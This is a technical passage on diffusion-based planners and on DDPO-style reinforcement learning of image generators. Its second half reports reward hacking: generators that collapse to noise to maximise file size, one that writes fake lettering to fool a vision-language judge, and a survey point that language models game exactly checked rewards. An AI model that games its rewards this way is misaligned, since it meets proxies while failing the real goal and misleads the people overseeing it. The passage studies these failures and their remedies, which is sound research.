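Part of Diffuser's maze result comes from a hand-designed controller. The Diffuser paper describes its maze plans as open-loop, meaning that the ball follows one plan without replanning. According to *Diffusion Forcing* (2024), which Du also co-wrote, the code discards the plan's actions and uses the controller to steer the ball towards the planned states. The controller pushes harder the further the ball is from the planned state, and damps its speed. When Diffuser's own actions were used, the scores dropped dramatically, because those actions did not lead to the states they were paired with in the plan. *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (Yoon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) also uses a heuristic controller for its point mazes and cites Diffuser as the precedent.

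The maze scores therefore measure how well Diffuser finds routes. They are weak evidence that it can control a body, and the comparison with IQL is uneven because IQL had to produce every push itself. AntMaze has no such simple controller, and there IQL outscores Diffuser instead. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025) collects published results for four AntMaze datasets, on which Diffuser averages 13.3 and IQL 57.1.

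*Diffusion Forcing* fixes the mismatch by giving each environment step its own noise level. The planner can then fully denoise the next few steps while distant ones are still noisy, so later steps follow from earlier ones. The actions it generated worked without a controller, and it beat Diffuser in all six maze settings.

*Diffusion Forcing* also addresses the problem of lucky outcomes. Diffuser, like Trajectory Transformer, generates an action together with its result. In the earlier choice between a gamble that returns ±10 and a safe option that returns 6 or 4, weighting by $\exp(J)$ gives the lucky +10 about 55 times the weight of the 6, so Diffuser would also favour the gamble. *Diffusion Forcing* samples several futures for the same next step and averages their guidance, which brings the planner closer to maximising the average return.

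### Six thousand diffusion planners

Lu and colleagues tested Diffuser's design choices by training and evaluating more than 6,000 diffusion models. They searched for the best overall design, then changed one component at a time. They used Maze2D, AntMaze and Franka Kitchen, in which a simulated arm does a series of kitchen tasks.

The table compares Diffuser's gradient guidance with two alternatives. One draws 50 unguided plans and keeps the one a learned critic scores highest. The other, *classifier-free guidance*, gives the trajectory model a target return as input and amplifies the effect of that input on each denoising step. The table gives each method's average score at the spacing between planned states that worked best for it.

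| Method | Maze2D | AntMaze | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unguided plans, critic picks one | 163.6 | 83.2 | 83.8 |
| Gradient guidance, as in Diffuser | 127.3 | 71.3 | 62.3 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 93.5 | 57.1 | 88.6 |
| One unguided plan | 58.8 | 68.3 | 64.5 |

Selection beat gradient guidance everywhere, and it has no guidance strength to tune. In Kitchen, gradient guidance was no better than no guidance. Selection also beat classifier-free guidance, except in Kitchen. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because selection can only choose among plans that the model already tends to produce, so it works when the log contains many near-optimal runs. The maze logs contain many such runs, but most of the Kitchen data is mediocre.

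Yoon and colleagues also found that in larger mazes, drawing many plans and keeping the best did little or no better than using a single Diffuser plan. On the largest point maze, Diffuser succeeded in 0% of runs and the best-of-many version in 4%. If almost no sample reaches the goal, there are almost no good plans for a critic to select. Yoon and colleagues instead divide the plan into sections and search over them as a tree. Their method tries each section with stronger or weaker guidance, quickly sketches the rest of the route, and returns to the branches that score well. It succeeded in every run on the same maze. On the second-largest maze, the search took about a minute.

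Lu and colleagues also replaced the U-Net with a Transformer, which can relate any two steps of the plan directly. The Transformer scored higher on eight of nine datasets. The gap was modest in Maze2D but much larger in Kitchen, where the Transformer scored 83.8 and the best U-Net scored 32.0. In Kitchen, the Transformer attended more to distant steps than to near ones. This is evidence against the idea that local consistency is the right foundation for a planner, although the study doesn't establish exactly why Transformers do better.

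Two further changes helped. The first was to plan only states and use a separate network, an *inverse dynamics model*, to predict the action that leads from one state to the next. When plans covered every environment step, this raised the Kitchen average from 52.3 to 77.5 and the AntMaze average from 44.2 to 57.8, but made little difference in Maze2D. This result is consistent with the finding that Diffuser's actions did not match its states. The second change was to include only every few steps in the plan, so that a plan of the same size reaches further ahead. The score depended on the spacing. In AntMaze, planning every 25th step scored 83.2, but planning every fifth step scored only 29.6.

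The best design still denoises a whole trajectory at once, but it drops Diffuser's guidance and U-Net and no longer generates actions jointly with states.

### Planners in 2026

Recent planners use the diffusion model to propose candidates and add other components to check them. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) restores the separate dynamics model that Diffuser had merged into the diffusion model. A diffusion model proposes action sequences, and learned models of dynamics, reward and value score them. Beam search then fixes the actions one at a time. At each step, it adds noise to the remaining actions, denoises them again to produce variants, and keeps the best. Unlike Diffuser, the method learns online from its own trials.

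On a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place using camera images, the method succeeded 99% of the time after a million environment steps, compared with 33% for the best competitor. That competitor used the same learned dynamics and value models but drew its candidates from a Gaussian, so the difference can be credited to the diffusion proposals. The scoring models also matter. On Walker2d, the full method earned a return of 5,546, against 3,177 when it only picked the best of one batch of samples. With a single dynamics model instead of several used to check one another, the return fell to 1,998, as one would expect if the planner were exploiting that model's errors.

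Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling*, develop the stitching idea. Their diffusion model learns only from short video clips of a robot at work. To make a long plan, it denoises a chain of overlapping clips, and guidance pushes the model's current estimates of the finished frames to match where neighbouring clips overlap. Earlier methods matched the noisy frames instead, which produced blurry, inconsistent plans. An inverse dynamics model then turns the finished video into robot movements.

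The method succeeded 54% of the time across 82 combinations of start and goal absent from the demonstrations, compared with 16% for CompDiffuser, an earlier stitching method. A diffusion model that imitates actions directly nearly matched the new method on familiar combinations (56% against 59%) but fell to 15% on unfamiliar ones. On a real robot arm, the planner completed 18 of 20 attempts at two unfamiliar tasks.

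### From plans back to single actions

Levine's lab also used generative models to choose one action at a time instead of generating a plan, with a Q-function to estimate the long-term result. Lu and colleagues found that this approach, called a *diffusion policy*, is strong where looking ahead matters least. The best diffusion policy in their comparison averaged 89.1 on locomotion, against 83.5 for their own planner. Even in the mazes, the planner's lead over a well-tuned policy was small (83.2 against 80.5 in AntMaze), and it led by a wide margin only in Kitchen.

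IDQL, a 2023 method that Janner and Levine both worked on, trains a diffusion model to imitate the recorded actions and trains IQL's Q-function separately. At each step it draws many candidate actions, rather than plans, and uses the Q-function to choose among them; 256 candidates is a recommended setting. Lu and colleagues list an AntMaze average of 75.2 for IDQL and 57.1 for IQL, but they also list a replication in which IDQL reached only 59.8, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

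Drawing hundreds of candidates is slow. The obvious alternative is to train the generator itself to produce actions with high Q-values, but then the training signal has to pass back through every generation step, which is costly and often unstable. Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, avoid this with two networks. The first is a *flow* model, a relative of diffusion that learns a velocity at each point and follows it from noise to data. It only imitates the log. The second network, $\mu_\omega$, turns a state $s$ and noise $z$ into an action in a single pass, and training minimises

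$$-Q\big(s, \mu_\omega(s,z)\big) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \mu_\omega(s,z) - \mu_\theta(s,z) \big\rVert^2$$

where $\mu_\theta(s,z)$ is the flow model's action for the same noise. The first term seeks a high Q-value and the second keeps the action close to something the log supports, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Because different noise can still lead to different actions, the fast network can keep two distinct ways round an obstacle, which a single Gaussian cannot. After training, the robot needs only the fast network, so *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the method with removing the cost of step-by-step generation entirely.

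Park and colleagues tested Flow Q-Learning on 73 tasks and report that it often did significantly better than both Gaussian and diffusion policies, especially where the recorded actions were varied. Neither IDQL nor Flow Q-Learning uses reward to train its multi-step generator. DDPO, by contrast, trains an image generator's denoising steps directly on reward.

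## DDPO: training an image generator by reinforcement learning, and how it exploited its rewards

DDPO starts with a working image generator and a reward function that scores any finished picture. The generator draws a batch of pictures, the reward function scores them, and training makes the denoising steps that produced the high-scoring pictures more probable. DDPO needs only the score, not the reward gradient that guidance requires, so the reward can be as simple as the size of a JPEG file.

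### Denoising as a series of decisions

To make good outputs more probable, an algorithm normally has to compute how probable they were. With a language model this is easy, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a diffusion model, the probability of a finished picture $x^0$ given a prompt $c$ is

$$p_\theta(x^0 \mid c) = \int p(x^K) \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_\theta(x^{k-1} \mid x^k, c)\; dx^{1:K}$$

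The integral covers every sequence of noisy images that could have ended in that picture, which makes it intractable. Black and colleagues avoid it by recording the sequence of Gaussian draws that the generator actually made, and they treat those steps as a decision-making task:

| Part of the task | In the image generator |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, $(c, k, x^k)$ |
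| Action | The next, slightly cleaner image, $x^{k-1}$ |
| Policy | The denoising step, $p_\theta(x^{k-1} \mid x^k, c)$ |
| Reward | $r(x^0, c)$ after the last step, and 0 before it |

The result of each action is certain, since each step starts from the image that the previous step produced. There is no learned model of the world to exploit, although the reward can still be wrong.

The probability of a whole sequence is a product over its steps, so its logarithm is a sum. The gradient of the average reward is therefore

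$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x^0, c) \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x^{k-1} \mid x^k, c) \Big]$$

This is a *policy gradient*, in the form known as REINFORCE. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu_\theta$ and fixed standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the log-probability is $-\lVert x^{k-1} - \mu_\theta \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_k^2$ plus a constant, so raising it moves the mean towards the value that the generator drew. Suppose the mean for one number in the image was 0.50 and the generator drew 0.53. If the finished picture scored well, the update moves the mean slightly above 0.50. One picture is weak evidence that 0.53 was a better value, because the score also depends on thousands of other draws, but their effects average out over many pictures.

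### One update

Some prompts score higher than others whatever the generator does. Black and colleagues therefore subtract the running mean reward for each prompt and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose a picture of a wolf scores 6.4, and recent wolf pictures have averaged 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The picture's weight is

$$A = \frac{6.4 - 6.0}{0.2} = +2$$

All 50 denoising steps behind the picture get this weight. A wolf picture that scored 5.8 would give each of its steps a weight of −1, making them less probable. The method cannot identify which of the 50 steps made a picture good or bad.

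REINFORCE allows only one update per batch, because its formula assumes that the pictures come from the current generator. A second version of DDPO reuses the batch by *importance sampling*, which corrects for the change in the generator with the ratio

$$\rho_k = \frac{p_\theta(x^{k-1} \mid x^k, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x^{k-1} \mid x^k, c)}$$

where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ are the parameters that produced the batch. The correction becomes unreliable if the two generators drift apart, so training borrows a safeguard from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and maximises

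$$\sum_{k} \min\big(\rho_k A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_k,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

Black and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.0001, far below the usual range. For the wolf picture, the objective stops increasing with a step's probability once the step's ratio passes 1.0001. If all 50 steps reached that limit, the whole sequence would be only about 0.5% more probable than before. In each round, the generator draws a new batch of 256 pictures and is then updated four times in small steps. Reaching 50,000 pictures takes about 200 rounds, or four hours on a cluster of Google's AI chips.

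### Imitating the best pictures instead

*Reward-weighted regression* (RWR) needs fewer changes to ordinary diffusion training. It adds fresh noise to the generator's own pictures and trains the network to remove it, weighting each picture's loss in proportion to $\exp(\beta r)$. A cruder version trains only on the best 10% of pictures, much like the filtered imitation that performed about as well as Decision Transformer.

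Black and colleagues attribute RWR's weakness to two approximations. Weighted imitation maximises reward only approximately, and the denoising loss is only a substitute for the likelihood of a picture. RWR's weights are also never negative, so a low-scoring picture has little or no influence, whereas in DDPO it makes the generator less likely to produce similar ones.

With the same number of reward evaluations, DDPO reached clearly higher rewards than both versions of RWR on all three tasks compared (small files, large files and aesthetic quality). DDPO's importance-sampling version did slightly better than its REINFORCE version, probably because it makes more updates per batch.

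### What the generator learned to draw

The experiments retrained Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public text-to-image model, with four rewards:

| Reward | How the program computes it | What the pictures became |
|---|---|---|
| Compressibility | Minus the JPEG file size, at a fixed resolution | Blurred animals without backgrounds |
| Incompressibility | The JPEG file size | Sharp edges and fine-grained noise, sometimes extra animals |
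| Aesthetic quality | A predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings | Stylised line drawings |
| Prompt alignment | Similarity between the prompt and an AI model's description of the picture | Closer matches to the prompt, in a cartoon style |

For the prompt "wolf", training raised the aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.63, while guidance alone reached 6.14. Training raised the predictor's score even though, as Black and colleagues later disclosed, the version they had used was "not exactly… correct" because of a problem involving number formats on Google's chips.

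The alignment reward replaces human raters with a *vision-language model*, a network that takes images and text as input and produces text. The model, LLaVA, receives the image and the question "what is happening in this image?", and BERTScore measures how much of the prompt's meaning appears in the answer. The prompts combined 45 animals with one of three activities, riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The original generator never produced images matching some of these prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues argue that training on that prompt alone would probably have failed because there would have been no reward to learn from, so the improvement must have come from training on other prompts.

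The effects also spread beyond the training prompts. The aesthetic style appeared in pictures of unfamiliar animals and household objects, and the alignment training helped with "a capybara washing dishes" and "a parrot driving a car". Black and colleagues found much weaker transfer to inanimate subjects, such as a tree riding a bike. The evidence is a set of sample pictures, so it doesn't show how often the transfer works.

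The prompts did not specify a cartoon style. Black and colleagues suspect that the original training data contained many more drawings than photographs of animals doing human things, so a cartoon was the easiest way to match the prompt. The images did match their prompts better after training, so this is not clearly reward exploitation, but it shows that a property the reward does not measure can change a great deal.

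DDPO has since fallen behind other methods. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared it with GRPO and with their own method in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*. GRPO draws a group of pictures for each prompt and scores each one relative to the group. Their method trains a second network to predict the final reward from each noisy image, so that different steps can get different amounts of credit. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDPO raised the score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right number, colour and position, from 0.16 to 0.55. GRPO reached 0.59 and the new method 0.64. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DDPO's training diverged on GenEval and on a task that involves writing text in pictures, while the other two methods stayed stable.

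### Noise and miscounted turtles

With longer training, the rewards kept rising while the pictures degraded. Under the incompressibility reward, the animals eventually disappeared and only noise remained. JPEG saves space by exploiting regularities in a picture, and noise has almost none, so it produces large files. Black and colleagues report that on all their objectives "the model eventually destroys any meaningful image content".

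Training failed in a different way on a counting task, where Black and colleagues used prompts of the form "n animals", again with LLaVA as the judge. The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", which LLaVA interpreted as six turtles. Fooling a vision model with writing is called a *typographic attack*. Nobody designed this one; presumably some pictures contained scraps of lettering by chance, those pictures scored higher, and training made the lettering more common.

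These two failures have different causes. A computer measures file size exactly, so the noisy images really did satisfy the reward, and the mistake was in the objective, which didn't require the picture to still show an animal. The counting objective was reasonable, but the vision-language model was wrong about what the picture contained. A better vision-language model could fix the counting failure, but the file-size failure would remain however well file size was measured. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the related point that language models can exploit even rewards that a program checks exactly, because these rewards are narrow and leave much of the intended behaviour unchecked.

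In their one quantitative check for exploitation, Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward, a reward model learned from human judgements of pictures, and tracked the separate aesthetic score. That score dropped on one of four prompts within 25,000 reward queries. This suggests that exploitation is not immediate, but the test is small and depends on the aesthetic predictor giving worse pictures lower scores.

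The researchers looked through the saved versions of each model and chose one by hand from before the collapse to produce the paper's sample pictures. The pictures show what DDPO can do when a person chooses the stopping point. The May 2023 preprint discussed exploitation in its main text, but the published version moved the discussion to an appendix. Both left a solution to future work.

### Flaws that the rewards miss

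Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well common rewards detect bad pictures. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates pictures token by token rather than by diffusion, with four rewards: a human-preference predictor, an object detector, a vision-language judge of prompt alignment, and a combination of the first two. Visible flaws appeared under all four, including duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

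They then collected 202 pairs of pictures, one flawed and one clean for the same prompt, and checked which one each reward model scored higher. Random choice would pick the clean picture 50% of the time. The aesthetic predictor scored the clean picture higher 42% of the time, and ImageReward did so 68% of the time, counting ties as half. A stable aesthetic score, as in three of the four prompts in the DDPO check, is therefore weak evidence that the pictures were still good.

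As a remedy, Hong and colleagues add another reward, the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. They refined the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled pictures. The clean picture then scored higher in 80% of the pairs, though that figure would be too high if the test pairs overlap with the labelled pictures. Adding this reward to the human-preference reward raised a separate realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. But the new reward also relies on a vision-language model, so the image generator might learn to exploit it too with longer training.

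### Keeping the generator close to the original

Another approach limits how far training can move the generator. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed a method almost identical to DDPO at the same time and added a penalty based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They worried that training on reward alone would erode the skill of the original model. The divergence between finished pictures is intractable, for the same reason as their likelihood, but the sum of the divergences at each step is an upper bound on it. Training therefore maximises

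$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\, r(x^0, c) - \beta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(x^{k-1} \mid x^k, c)\,\Vert\, p_{\text{pre}}(x^{k-1} \mid x^k, c)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the original generator and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. When both steps are Gaussians with the same spread, each KL term is simply the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma_k^2$. Fan and colleagues found that the method generally beat supervised fine-tuning on both prompt alignment and image quality.

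It is less clear that such a penalty prevents exploitation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this in language models. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and then optimised a language model against a proxy. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score during reinforcement learning followed

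$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the proxy. The gold score rises, peaks and then falls, even while the proxy score is still climbing. A KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at any given distance. It only made the model stop sooner, so Gao and colleagues compare its effect to early stopping, with the warning that the result may depend on their training settings.

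Liang and colleagues saw much the same in diffusion models. The penalty slowed training, but once runs with and without it had reached similar rewards, their pictures showed similar flaws when compared by eye. Combining rewards worked better. Training on GenEval alone produced the right objects with little or no background, and adding a human-preference score brought back richer scenes. With enough training, models could still come to rely on shortcuts, so Liang and colleagues also recommend early stopping.

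### More selective penalties

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the KL penalty only to suspicious pictures. It ranks each batch by the training reward and by two other reward models, and penalises the roughly 10% that the training reward ranks much higher than the others do. It also updates the reference model periodically, so that the penalty doesn't hold the generator to its original abilities, and gives extra weight to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group.

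He et al. tested GARDO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with GRPO as the underlying algorithm. They did not use HPSv3, a model that predicts human preferences, in training.

| Method | Text task: reward | Text task: HPSv3 | GenEval task: reward | GenEval task: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| KL penalty on every picture | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
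| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The uniform penalty protected quality but lost much of the reward, as early stopping would. GARDO reached the same GenEval reward as training without a penalty and kept most of the quality, so slower training can't explain its advantage. The advantage more likely comes from the extra information in the other two reward models and from the diversity weighting. Without that weighting, HPSv3 on the GenEval task fell to 8.61.

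He and colleagues also found a problem with dividing by the standard deviation, which DDPO does too. If the wolf pictures' scores had a standard deviation of 0.002, a picture scoring 0.004 above the mean would get the same weight of +2, though a difference that small is probably noise in the reward model. Leaving out the division reduced exploitation, but the HPSv3 score still ended well below the original generator's.

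Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *NORMGUARD*, target one specific kind of damage in flow models. They found that reinforcement learning lengthens the velocities that carry noise to a finished picture by 5% to 15%, which shows up as harsh contrast, oversharpened edges and unnatural colours. Shortening the velocities after training doesn't help, because the rest of the network has adapted to them. Pan and colleagues instead add a penalty during training:

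$$\lambda \max\left(0,\ \frac{\lVert v_\theta \rVert^2 - \lVert v_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}{\lVert v_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}\right)$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the velocity in the model being trained, $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's velocity at the same point, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless $v_\theta$ is longer than $v_{\text{ref}}$, and it does not restrict the direction of $v_\theta$.

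Across all seven combinations of model, algorithm and reward, two AI judges preferred the pictures from models trained with the penalty. A detector of AI-generated images rated those pictures more realistic in six of the seven, and the rewards hardly changed. In one setting, Pan and colleagues also compared the model trained with the penalty to earlier checkpoints from training without it, and the model trained with the penalty scored better than all of them on reward, realism and judged quality. However, they did not test the penalty on methods that train through likelihood ratios, as DDPO does. Limiting velocity would also not specifically prevent a generator from writing "sixx" above eight turtles.
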